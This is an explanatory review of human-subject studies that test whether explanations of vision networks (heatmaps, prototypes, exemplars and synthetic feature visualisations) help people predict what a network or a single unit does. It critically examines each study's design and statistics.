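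### Heatmaps against prototypes

In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues compared two kinds of heatmap with two kinds of prototype in 19 studies of 50 people each. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a network that scores small patches of the image for each class and adds up the scores, so its heatmaps show the actual calculation. The prototypes came from ProtoPNet and from ProtoTree, which makes a sequence of yes-or-no checks, each for one prototype.

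In one task, participants saw a photograph with a single explanation and judged whether the model was right. In another, they saw four explanations, each for a different possible class, and picked the class they thought was correct. In the bird studies, Kim and colleagues hid the names of the classes so that people had to rely on the explanations. This also meant there was no group without explanations, because such a group could only have guessed. The results for bird species were:

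| Explanation | Judged right when the model was right | Judged right when the model was wrong | Found the correct class among four (model right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. The ranking of the methods depended on the task. Grad-CAM was clearly best when people chose among four classes, but a single Grad-CAM explanation barely helped them tell right predictions from wrong ones. ProtoPNet helped most with that task, and people believed its right predictions almost 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones.

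The participants who saw heatmaps also predicted which of the four classes the *model* would choose, a task much closer to forward simulation. When the model was wrong, people with Grad-CAM identified its choice 53.6% of the time but the true class only 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. The heatmap for the model's choice evidently tended to look the most convincing, which helped people predict the output but led them away from the true class.

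BagNet gives the clearest evidence that people can fail to identify a model's choice even when the heatmaps reveal it. The model always chooses the class with the most strongly activated heatmap, so the four heatmaps together contain the answer. People identified the model's choice 50.4% of the time when it was right and 30.0% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. Kim and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps for the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart.

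HIVE did not run this test of output prediction on the two prototype methods, so it can't show whether prototypes make a model more predictable than heatmaps do. Its comparison on the other tasks is also rough, because the explanations came from different networks and the researchers simplified some of them heavily. For example, ProtoTree can take ten steps to reach an answer, but participants worked through only the last two. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for hiding the prototypes' activation values and splitting the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models reach a decision.

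Participants' similarity ratings also differed from the models' scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the two was 0.06. An explanation based on resemblance is hard to use if the reader doesn't see the resemblance. Even so, participants would on average have given up explanations only for a model that was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, depending on the stakes.

### A more faithful explanation by parts

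*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, November 2026) reports a comparison that used explanations designed to be as faithful as possible. It starts from a weakness of vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and repeatedly mix information among them. After a few layers, the numbers stored for a bird's beak also reflect the rest of the bird. When the researchers made a version of ProtoPNet process each explained region on its own, its accuracy at identifying bird species fell from 82.9% to 42.6%.

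Their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, divides the object into six parts and processes each one separately. It also scores pairs of parts, and the total for each class is an exact sum:

score for class c = Σ scores of the parts + Σ scores of the pairs

On birds, the contribution the explanation assigned to a part had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing that part. No competing method exceeded 0.34.

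The researchers then ran a pilot study with 33 people, who each saw explanations from Grad-CAM and three part-based models, IsoPartFormer, ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer. Participants looked at four explanations for different species and picked the one they thought belonged to the true species. The researchers compared these picks with the true species and the model's choice, and counted a match with the model's choice as a successful prediction.

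| Explanation | Picked the true species | Matched the model's choice | Judging if the model was right (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% | 53.4% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% | 64.6% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% |

The last column comes from a separate task that showed one explanation at a time, where guessing would give 50%. Each figure in the first two columns is based on 99 answers, three per person. IsoPartFormer's advantage in finding the true species was significant only against PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02), and Tomczyk and colleagues report no significance test for matching the model's choice. They conclude that faithful explanations make a model's decisions easier to anticipate, but the 51.5% is only weak evidence for this.

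A bigger problem is that the study never asked people to predict the model's answers. Judging by the percentages, IsoPartFormer was wrong on 50 of its 99 trials. On those, people picked the true species 15 times and the model's wrong answer 23 times. The study counts those 23 answers as successful predictions, but the participants were trying to name the bird, and the explanation had led them to the same mistake as the model.

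## Real images against synthetic images for predicting what a unit responds to

The experiments described so far mostly asked people to predict or judge a network's final answer, and many people relied on belief projection. Belief projection does little to help them predict what a single unit in the middle of the network responds to, because they have no answer of their own to project onto it.

A network computes its answer from thousands of units, so someone who knew what each one responds to could, in principle, trace why the network mistook a barn for a flagpole. Researchers often study units with feature visualisation, which uses optimisation to create synthetic images that strongly activate a unit. If the 2017 Distill article is right that optimisation separates what a unit responds to from things that often appear alongside it, synthetic images should help people predict a unit's responses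 at least as well as photographs do.

Borowski and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1, the ImageNet classifier used in the Distill article, and made their synthetic images with that article's method and settings. They included exemplars only as a simple baseline, and were surprised when the exemplars helped people more than the synthetic images did.

### One trial, step by step

The researchers ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through the network and sorted them by how strongly they activated a given unit. When a trial used nine strong and nine weak exemplars, these came from the two ends of the list. The strong query photograph came from ranks 91 to 110, and the weak one from the bottom 20. The photographs at the bottom produced negative activations, not just zero, because the researchers measured activation before the network replaces negative values with zero.

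One of the units, in a middle layer, seems to respond to eyes or to round, earth-coloured shapes. A participant sits in a darkened room, chin on a rest, and sees two query photographs in the middle of the screen, one of them of a frog. On one side are nine synthetic images that activate the unit strongly, with eyes and earthy colours, and on the other are nine that activate it weakly, with eyes and limb-like shapes. The frog resembles both sets, so the participant has to decide which resemblance matters. They click 1, 2 or 3 next to their chosen photograph to show how confident they are, with no time limit. A green box then appears around the correct photograph, the frog. Eight of ten participants chose correctly for this unit with synthetic references, and nine did with exemplars.

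Those ten people, all familiar with convolutional networks, took part in the first experiment. Each judged 45 units three times, once with synthetic references, once with exemplars and once with no references. The query photographs were new each time, and the researchers varied whether synthetic images or exemplars came first.

The second experiment had 23 participants, 10 experts and 13 lay people, and covered 80 units, 60 of which were new. The researchers told the lay people that the strong images were the "favorite images" of a "computer program". The experiment also varied whether people saw one or nine reference images of each kind, and whether they saw any weak images.

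### Exemplars win

The table gives the share of correct choices, with margins of two standard errors. Guessing would give 50%.

| References shown | Exemplars | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |
| One strong, second experiment | 73 ± 4% | 65 ± 5% |

Without references, people in the first experiment answered correctly close to 50% of the time, so the query photographs alone did not reveal the answer. Synthetic images clearly helped, but exemplars helped more. When people answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with exemplars than with synthetic images, and much more often very confident.

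Because half of all guesses are right, the raw percentages make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose people know the answer for a share k of the trials and guess on the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1

On that assumption, people in the first experiment knew the answer in 84% of trials with exemplars and 64% with synthetic images. With a single strong image, they knew it in 46% and 30% of trials, respectively. The assumption is crude, since people can also have a hunch that is right more often than not, but it gives a better sense of scale.

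With the same display, the gap between exemplars and synthetic images grew from 10 points in the first experiment to 19 in the second. Accuracy with exemplars hardly changed, while accuracy with synthetic images fell by 10 points. The new units may have been harder to visualise. The researchers used the same settings for every layer, and they mention that tuning them to each layer might have raised scores. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but exemplars gave higher accuracy under all four displays in the second experiment and in most layers of the network.

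Real images did not work better than synthetic ones for every unit. For one unit in the first experiment, only four of ten people chose correctly with synthetic images, while nine did with real images. For another unit, it was the other way round. With ten answers per unit, some reversals will happen by chance, but the researchers also saw a likely reason, which was that the less helpful reference images were very varied in both cases.

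Experts in neural networks did no better than lay people at matching images to a unit (p = 0.44), though the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference.

Critics had also suspected that published visualisations look clear because researchers pick the clearest units. To check, Borowski and colleagues included nine units that either they or the Distill article had picked as easy to interpret. People did slightly better on these than on random units, but the difference was not significant for synthetic images (p = 0.18) or for exemplars (p = 0.59). Pooling the two kinds of reference revealed a small effect (p = 0.035). Hand-picking may therefore help a little, but not nearly enough to explain why people could use the synthetic images at all.

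### Matching photographs with photographs

The comparison may favour real images because they are photographs, like the query images. People may look for the query that resembles the references, which is harder when the references are synthetic images with odd colours and repeated patterns.

The objection concerns more than style, because the Distill article's claim was about telling what causes a unit to respond from what usually appears with the cause, and this test mostly doesn't separate the two. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and the photographs that activate it most all show cows in a field. Someone who sees these photographs may conclude that the unit responds to cows. The strong query comes from near the top of the same list, so it probably shows a cow in a field too, and the wrong theory gives the right answer. A synthetic image of nothing but grass would teach the correct rule,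 but knowing that rule would hardly improve anyone's score. To separate the two theories, the researchers would need photographs such as a cow on a beach and an empty lawn.

Borowski and colleagues give two replies to the concern that exemplars may have had an "unfair advantage". First, they say explanations are mainly supposed to tell people how a unit behaves on natural inputs, so natural inputs are the right test. Second, supporters of feature visualisation had presented its freedom from real photographs as a strength, and if that freedom helps people understand real photographs, it should have improved their predictions here.

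The first reply is convincing for predicting a unit's response to images like those in ImageNet. If grass and cows nearly always appear together, "cows" is a good enough rule. The reply is less convincing for unusual inputs, such as the husky in the snow, where the things that usually appear together do not. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) addressed this concern by covering part of a photograph, and also found no significant advantage for synthetic images.

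The synthetic images may also be harder to use because they typically activate a unit about ten times as strongly as the photographs that activate it most. The researchers tried stopping the optimisation early, once the activation matched that of the photographs, but the resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful. A synthetic image is therefore something like a caricature of what the unit responds to, and people have to work out what the feature looks like when it isn't exaggerated.

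### Two extremes and a process of elimination

The task is also much easier than predicting how a unit responds to an arbitrary image, because the strong query ranks in the top 0.3% of photographs and the weak one in the bottom 0.1%. A person who can tell these extremes apart may not be able to tell which of two photographs from the middle of the range activates the unit more.

Borowski and colleagues aimed to estimate an upper bound, and they warn that people might do worse with less extreme queries. That aim is a fair defence of the design, but it means the 92% is better read as the most that exemplars can help than as a measure of how well people understand units. Later experiments used harder queries and other networks. The easy task shouldn't have inflated the exemplars' lead through a ceiling effect, because scores near 100% leave less room for one.

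People can also find the strong query by ruling out the weak one. Several participants described doing this, and three stressed how much the weak reference images had helped them. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, show a trial from a later experiment in which people can quickly see from the weak references that the unit isn't a corn detector. That is enough to choose the right query, even though it's hard to say what the strong references have in common.

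To measure how well people can do by elimination alone, the researchers replaced the useful strong references with photographs from the middle of the ranking (25,000th of 50,000), which carry little or no information about the unit. If people needed to understand what the unit responds to, they should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for units in a ResNet-50 (62 people) and 53.6% for units in a vision transformer, ViT-B/32 (46 people). Both scores were significantly above chance, but the significance test treated every answer as independent even though each person gave 40.

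Some of the apparent understanding in this kind of test is therefore elimination, and how much depends on the network. This weakens the absolute scores more than the comparison between exemplars and synthetic images. When people in Borowski's second experiment saw one strong image and no weak ones, they couldn't use weak references to eliminate anything, and exemplars still led by about eight points.

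Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants found the right photograph, and couldn't see how the participants had done it. A correct choice shows that a person found some useful resemblance, but not that they could say what the unit detects.

### Visualisations that mislead

Several of the same researchers later asked whether people should rely on synthetic images at all. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that the visualisations showed unrelated patterns, even the *Mona Lisa*, while accuracy on real photographs barely changed. Someone inspecting a network supplied by another party therefore can't assume that its visualisations show what its units respond to.

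Most networks haven't been tampered with in this way, so the researchers also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by visualisations of output classes with those produced by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of one class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations' scores stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

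This could explain why exemplars work better, as Geirhos and colleagues suggest. Exemplars pass the check automatically because they are photographs. But the check covered class units in the final layer, while Borowski's participants judged units in earlier layers, so the link between the two results is still a conjecture.

The paper also proves a limit on what any such image can guarantee. Suppose someone knows which image activates a unit most, which activates it least, and both activation values. For any other image x, they can always guess the midpoint, and their error will be at most half the range:

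| f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2 | ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

If the unit ranges from 0 to 10, a guess of 5 is never off by more than 5. The theorem is that no way of reading the two images can guarantee a smaller error, even for someone who knows that the unit belongs to a neural network. The proof constructs two units with the same highest and lowest points. Halfway between those points, one unit is at 0 and the other is at 10. Both units have the same two visualisations, so the viewer must make the same guess for both, and that guess will be off by at least 5 for one of them.

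Geirhos and colleagues explain that the theorem is consistent with people's 82% accuracy because it concerns what visualisations can guarantee. A person can be right about many actual units even if some other possible unit would have fooled them. Training may well tend to produce units whose visualisations don't mislead people, but nobody has shown that it does, and a viewer can't tell from the picture whether a unit is one of them. Borowski's task was also easier, because it involved two hand-chosen extremes instead of any possible input. The theorem doesn't show that visualisations are useless, but it is a reason to check what they suggest against other evidence.

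The same argument applies to exemplars. Two units can share their top ten photographs and differ on the eleventh, and people can build networks whose top photographs are misleading. The paper therefore suggests that even a combination of both kinds of image may not always be reliable.

### Newer ways of making synthetic images

Borowski's results apply to one visualisation method from 2017. Researchers have since developed others, and have tested at least two of them on people.

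The first, MACO, comes from Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. Any image can be written as a sum of waves of brightness and colour, from very broad to very fine. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is where its crests fall. In modern networks, the older method puts far more strength into the fine waves than photographs have, and the result looks like noise. MACO fixes every magnitude r at its average over real photographs and adjusts only the phases φ:

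φ* = arg max over φ of a( F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}) )

Here a is the unit's activation and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. During the search, the program also crops the image at random and adds noise, so the result doesn't depend on a few exact pixels.

The team tested MACO on 174 people, using output units from three networks and a task in which each query photograph has a different part covered. People who saw MACO's images chose correctly significantly more often than people who saw images from the older method, who did not do significantly better than people who saw no visualisation. No group saw exemplars, but the paper cites the finding that exemplars are more useful, which it attributes partly to how unrealistic the older synthetic images look.

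*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes synthetic images even more realistic. It takes real photographs, or crops of them, that strongly activate a unit and records the distribution of the activations they produce in several layers of the network. It then adjusts a synthetic image until its activations have a similar distribution. For inner units, it uses layer-wise relevance propagation to give more weight to the activations that matter to the unit, so that an image for a unit that responds to beaks, for example, doesn't include the grass behind a bird.

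In one study, 58 volunteers rated VITAL's images above those from other methods. For inner units, however, they rated how well each synthetic image matched a set of exemplars, which measures resemblance rather than prediction. A second study gave 42 people a two-choice task like MACO's. For nine inner units, they chose correctly 95.24% of the time with VITAL, 88.89% with MACO and 87.30% with the older method. If the questions were divided evenly, each method got 126 answers, of which 120, 112 and 110 were correct. A simple test of the eight-answer difference between VITAL and MACO gives p ≈ 0.06, and the value would probably be higher if the test allowed for each person answering several questions.

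Görgün and colleagues report no results for people who saw exemplars or for people who saw nothing. The missing exemplar group matters especially for VITAL, which needs strongly activating photographs to make its image. Anyone who can produce a VITAL image of an inner unit already has the exemplars, so the practical question is whether people learn anything from the image that they don't learn from the photographs. Neither this study nor MACO's can answer that.

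In the main experiments of their 2026 study, which also measured elimination, Colin and colleagues used a clicking task instead of the two-choice task. They showed people a MACO image, nine exemplars and a heatmap for each exemplar, then asked them to click where a feature would appear in a new photograph. The features were combinations of units, which are more likely than individual units to have a single meaning. There was no wrong photograph to rule out, so people couldn't answer by elimination. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is the best possible click, the median score ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 across six networks. People can therefore often predict where a feature will appear, but because everyone saw all three aids, we can't tell from the scores whether the synthetic image helped.

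## Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

In the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, participants answered correctly 92% of the time with exemplars and 82% with synthetic images, but the task rarely separated what causes a unit to respond from what usually appears alongside the cause. Supporters of feature visualisation say synthetic images help most with making that distinction. The Distill article *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose strongest photographs show animal faces, while its synthetic image suggests that only the snouts matter. Another unit's photographs show clouds, but its synthetic image suggests that it responds to anything fluffy. If synthetic images do reveal the cause, people who see them should be better at predicting how the first unit's response changes when the snout in a photograph is covered.

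*Feature Visualization* still uses photographs alongside synthetic images. One of its synthetic images seemed to show the top of a dog's head, but a more varied set suggested that the unit responded mostly to the texture of fur. The article checked this against photographs that activate the unit, which included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. It also reports that the harder the optimisation pushes an image to look natural, the more likely the image is to include things that merely accompany what activates the unit. Real photographs are the most natural images, so they are the most likely to include such things.

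Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested the causal claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). The idea came from comments on the earlier study, including some from Chris Olah, the Distill article's first author. They reasoned that people who know what in an image makes a unit respond should be able to predict how hiding that part changes the response. The test is a form of counterfactual simulation in which people predict the response of a single unit instead of a model's final answer.

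### One photograph, two patches

The researchers used 18 units from InceptionV1, two from each of nine layers. For each unit, they chose photographs from the 20 that activated it most, out of about 600,000. A program then covered part of each photograph with a 90-by-90-pixel square, which hid about 16% of the image and was filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath. The program tried every position and kept the copies with the lowest and highest activation.

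Participants saw the original photograph with the two copies below it, and picked the copy that "the machine" would favour. The instructions explain the task with a picture of a bird and a dog by the water. The reference images show bird-like shapes. A patch covers the bird in one copy and the dog in the other, so the right choice is the copy where the bird is still visible. Most real trials were harder.

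Four groups saw nine reference images next to the photographs. One group saw synthetic images, made with the Distill article's method, and another saw exemplars. A third saw five exemplars and four synthetic images. The fourth saw exemplars that were blurred except for one square, placed where it kept the unit's activation highest. This showed people which part of each exemplar mattered most. A fifth group saw no reference images.

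Each group had 50 Mechanical Turk workers, who each answered 18 questions. The study's two first authors also answered every question under all five conditions, as experts who certainly understood the task. The table shows the share of correct choices, with margins of two standard errors. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% |
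| Exemplars | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% |
| Exemplars and synthetic | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% |
| Partly blurred exemplars | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |

The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic images, but its results section and the project page both give 67% for the crowd workers. The 68% is probably a mistake. Including the experts' answers in the average could produce it, but would also raise the figure for exemplars to about 69%, and the abstract gives no more than 67% for any alternative.

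Among the crowd workers, only the group without references differed significantly from the others. People got about 12 of the 18 questions right with synthetic images and 11 without references. Given the margins of error, the gain in accuracy was roughly 2 to 12 percentage points. Assuming people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in 34% of trials with synthetic images and 20% without references. Synthetic images and exemplars did not differ significantly, but either could be up to about five points better than the other.

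Some of the workers' gain over no references may come from screening rather than from the pictures. Workers who saw references had to get all four practice questions in a block right, within five attempts, or the researchers excluded their data. The group without references didn't have to pass this test, because its practice questions had no obvious answers, so the test may have removed some careless or confused people from only the other four groups. Experts showed a similar gain, but they always did the condition without references first and then saw the same photographs repeatedly.

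### Scoring 60% without knowing anything about the unit

People who saw no reference images had no information about the unit, yet they did better than chance. To find out how, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated what someone would score by following a simple rule on every trial.

| Rule for choosing a copy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The patch is farther from the centre | 49% |
| The patch hides less of the main object | 63% |
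| The patch hides a less varied area, such as plain sky | 63% |
| The patch hides an area people are less likely to look at | 61% |

For the last rule, the researchers used a program that predicts where people look in a picture. For the main-object rule, three of the researchers judged each pair of copies by eye. Their judgments were inconclusive for 58 of the 180 pairs, often because the photograph had no obvious main object, so the researchers filled in random choices for those pairs.

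Apart from the first, these rules work because the network learned to name objects. Its units tend to respond to parts of objects, or to textures found on them, so a patch over a dog usually lowers activation more than a patch over the lawn. A person who assumes the unit responds to "whatever the picture is of" can score about 60% without knowing anything specific about the unit. This resembles belief projection, except that people project their sense of what matters in the picture instead of their own answer.

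The 67% therefore looks less impressive than it did when compared with 50%, since it is only four points above the best of these rules. Taking a majority vote of the three researchers' judgments raises the main-object rule's score to 70%, higher than any group of crowd workers. That comparison is a little unfair to the workers, because a vote among three people reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but it shows how much of the task people can do without any explanation.

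Synthetic images seem to have changed people's choices, even though they barely changed the score. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of people agreed on which copy to choose at a level of 0.28 with no references, 0.33 with exemplars, and only 0.14 with synthetic images. The researchers suspect that people draw more consistent information from photographs because photographs are more familiar. Synthetic images may have led people to drop the obvious guess without giving them a shared idea of what to look for instead.

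### Where the exemplars' lead went

To check whether crowd workers were too careless to show a difference between exemplars and synthetic images, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the earlier task, with two different photographs, on Mechanical Turk. They recruited 130 people for each kind of reference. Accuracy was 84% with exemplars and 65% with synthetic images. Mechanical Turk workers therefore showed a large advantage for exemplars on this task, but none when predicting the effect of covering part of an image.

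The most likely reason is that both choices in the covering task come from the same photograph. In the earlier task, people could look for the query image that most resembled the exemplars overall, with similar animals, colours or scenery. In the covering task, the two copies share almost all of these features, so people have to work out which part of the resemblance matters. If this is right, much of the exemplars' advantage in the earlier task came from overall resemblance rather than a better understanding of what the unit detects.

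The tasks also differ in other ways. The covering task had no weak reference images, so people couldn't use them for elimination. It was also harder, and differences between explanations can disappear on a hard task because none of them helps much.

The partly blurred exemplars showed people the important region in nine photographs, which should have removed much of the confusion between a cause and its surroundings. Yet people who saw them scored 66%, so the weak result for synthetic images can't be entirely due to their strange appearance. People may have trouble applying what they learn from nine pictures to a tenth, or the question about the tenth may be too hard to answer from any picture of this kind.

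### Is one large patch a fair test?

For some of the Distill article's own examples, this task does not distinguish people who know what a unit responds to from people who are mistaken. Suppose a unit responds to snouts, but a person who has seen exemplars believes it responds to whole animal faces. The patch that lowers activation most will cover the snout, and it is large enough to cover much of the face as well. The person will expect that patch to have the largest effect and will choose correctly. Someone who learned about snouts from a synthetic image would make the same choice and score no higher.

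The patch test works better when the feature that activates a unit and the things that usually appear with it are in different parts of the image. In the earlier example of a grass unit whose exemplars all show cows, one patch can hide the cow and the other can hide some grass, so someone who thinks the unit responds to cows will choose differently from someone who thinks it responds to grass. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of whether synthetic images help people tell an object from its background, but a poor test of whether they help people tell an object from one of its parts. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that patches of a fixed size and shape limit the test's precision.

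A patch is also a clumsy way to remove a texture or colour that fills the whole picture. Wherever it goes, most of the texture remains, and the two copies may activate the unit almost equally. The researchers measured this as

relative difference = (activation of better copy − activation of worse copy) / activation of original

If the original photograph gives 10 and the copies give 9 and 3, the relative difference is 0.6. If the copies give 9 and 8, it is 0.1, and even someone who understands the unit well can do little better than guess. The differences varied widely between photographs, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger. People did well on one unit that seems to respond to yellow and black, but their accuracy was close to chance or just above it on most units, and clearly below chance on one.

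Another possible objection is that a photograph with a plain square on it isn't a normal photograph, so the network may respond to the square itself. The researchers compared the network's five most likely labels before and after covering and found agreement for 97.8% of the images. This suggests that the square didn't disrupt the network as a whole, although it doesn't show that every unit ignored the square's edges.

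Across these 18 units, the researchers found no sign that synthetic images helped people more than photographs did in deciding which of two large regions matters more. This counts against the broader claim that a synthetic image isolates what a unit responds to. If it did, it should often help with this decision, and help more than a photograph that mixes the cause with everything around it. Synthetic images may still have a smaller advantage, or one limited to fine distinctions.

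### Moving the second patch

The difficulty of the task depends heavily on where the patches are placed. Fel and colleagues found this when they used the task to test MACO, their method for making synthetic images. They asked about output units, which stand for whole classes such as "broccoli" or "Nile crocodile". In a pilot with 42 people, they placed the patches as Zimmermann and colleagues had, and even people who saw no visualisations were right 83% of the time. The answer was obvious because one patch usually hid the object and the other hid the background.

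For the main experiment, the researchers moved the second patch onto a different object or another part of the same one. MACO images then multiplied the odds of a correct choice by about 2.5 compared with no visualisation, or by about 2 when a mask hid the less important areas of the synthetic image. The older method's images multiplied the odds by about 1.3, which was not a significant gain. This is close to the estimate from the 2021 study, where the rise from 60% to 67% multiplied the odds by about 1.35, although only the 2021 study found a significant effect for the older method.

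MACO's larger gain is not strong evidence for the causal claim, because a viewer who recognises broccoli in the synthetic image can choose the copy where the broccoli is visible without knowing which property of broccoli the network relies on. Fel and colleagues point out that a visualisation may have to look unnatural to reveal a spurious cue, the same trade-off the Distill article described.

The 83% from the pilot is also a reason for caution about the later test of VITAL by Görgün and colleagues, because easy patch positions could account for some or most of the 87% that people scored with the older method's images.

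Researchers can also avoid large patches. In *Feature Accentuation* (2024), people chose between two images that both resembled a third, although only one of the two activated the unit. In the clicking task from Colin and colleagues, people can choose a spot much smaller than a 90-pixel square. The task scores each click against a RISE heatmap, which is made by masking random parts of the image, so people are still predicting which region matters when parts of the image are hidden.

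## Nine vision models, and harder test images

Most of the evidence on single units comes from InceptionV1, a small network from 2014, and from query photographs at the two ends of each unit's range. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the two-choice task on nine networks. For two of them, they then replaced the extreme query photographs with more ordinary ones.

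They had two reasons to think that larger networks might be easier to understand. Networks trained on more data make decisions that look more like people's, so they may rely on features that people recognise. A larger network also has more units, so there is less need for one unit to represent several unrelated features.

### About 80% for every network

The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1 (which the paper calls GoogLeNet), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Three were versions of ResNet-50. The standard version was trained on about a million ImageNet photographs. Another was trained on 400 million images with CLIP, a method that teaches a network to match pictures with captions. The third, a "robust" version, was trained to withstand tiny image changes designed to fool it. The other four networks were a wider ResNet, DenseNet-201 and two vision transformers,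 one of them also trained with CLIP.

The researchers picked 767 units at random, about 85 per network. Each Mechanical Turk worker judged 40 units, with nine strong and nine weak reference images on the screen and feedback after every answer. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, but only 76,000 passed the quality checks. The checks removed people who failed the practice questions, missed obvious test items or answered implausibly fast, so the scores come from fairly careful workers. About 10,000 responses failed only because the worker had already taken part.

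With exemplars, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Most of the differences between networks were not significant, and people did no better on any other network than on InceptionV1. They did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% and had no visible relationship with how well people predicted their units from exemplars.

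The experiment could have missed small differences. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units to detect a gap of ten percentage points, which they considered the smallest that would matter in practice. But the results showed no trend with scale, and even a modest benefit should have produced one.

Exemplars also beat synthetic images for all seven networks where the researchers tested both. They left the two vision transformers out of this comparison because the usual method produced no coherent pictures for them. The advantage for exemplars strengthens the result from Borowski and colleagues, who had used the same settings for every layer, which might have made their synthetic images less helpful. In the newer study, a program tuned the main settings for each unit, kept optimising until progress stalled, and looked for the most varied set of images that still activated the unit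 at least as strongly as any photograph did.

Synthetic images had the best chance of helping on the robust ResNet-50, because robust training removes many of the noisy patterns that the optimisation can produce. People who saw synthetic images did significantly better on the robust network than on the standard ResNet-50, and better than on any other network except InceptionV1. They still did far worse than people who saw exemplars.

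The small differences between networks are hard to interpret because people can partly solve this task by elimination, more easily for some networks than for others. Colin and colleagues point out that adjusting for elimination reverses the 2023 ranking of ResNet-50 and one of the vision transformers. ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer's score is about 26 points above the score possible by elimination alone, compared with 23 points for ResNet-50.

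### Moving the query photographs away from the peak

In the main experiment, the strong query came from just below the reference images in the ranking. Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the task with less extreme queries for the standard ResNet-50 and the CLIP version, still taking the reference images from the very top and bottom. The ranks in this table assume that ImageNet's training set has 1.28 million photographs.

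| Difficulty | Where the strong query came from | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Just below the reference images | 181st to 200th |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 12,800th |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 64,000th |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 192,000th |

The weak queries moved in from the other end by the same amount.

Accuracy with exemplars fell sharply at the medium level and kept falling as the queries became less extreme. At the medium level, accuracy with synthetic images dropped close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the researchers didn't test these images on harder queries. The paper plots these results without giving the percentages, but calls the drop "drastic".

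Nearly every unit became harder to predict. A unit's score on the easy task was a poor guide to how far its score would fall, so a high score on that task doesn't show that people understand the unit well in general. The researchers mistakenly used partly different units at each difficulty level, but the 63 units common to all levels showed the same decline.

Zimmermann and colleagues describe the medium task as only slightly harder. That is true in percentiles, since the strong query moves from about the 99.98th to the 99th, but it ends up more than sixty times further down the ranking. It still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 other photographs do, and the weak query still comes from the bottom hundredth. Anyone with a reasonable idea of what the unit responds to should be able to tell the two apart.

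Top exemplars may fail here because they show only the images that activate a unit most strongly. Suppose all nine exemplars show red double-decker buses. The unit might respond to red, to rows of windows or to large boxy vehicles, and another photograph of a red bus will activate it in each case. Further down the list, a photograph can have one of these properties without the others. The 12,800th might show a red barn, an office block or a white lorry, and people can't work out which to expect from the nine buses. It might also show a red bus far away in one corner, because a channel's activation is an average over the whole image.

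Most of a unit's activity lies in this lower range. The exemplars come from the 180 photographs that activate the unit most, and more than a million others activate it less. Understanding what the unit contributes when the network processes an ordinary photograph nearly always requires knowing how the unit behaves in this range.

### Is the harder task fair?

Zimmermann and colleagues anticipated the objection that a unit might behave one way at its highest activations and another way at moderate ones. The exemplars would then illustrate one behaviour while the query tested another, and nobody could be expected to answer correctly. They reasoned that two behaviours should produce separate humps in the distribution of the unit's activations, with a small one at the far end for the strongest images. They plotted the distribution for 15 random units, and each had a single hump that tapered off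 smoothly.

This defence has two weaknesses. The 15 units came from InceptionV1, which was not one of the two networks in the difficulty test. A unit that responds to more than one kind of image could also produce a smooth distribution. Say a unit responds strongly to cat faces and moderately to the fronts of cars. If each appears in one photograph in a hundred and their activation ranges overlap, the two groups will blend into one smooth tail.

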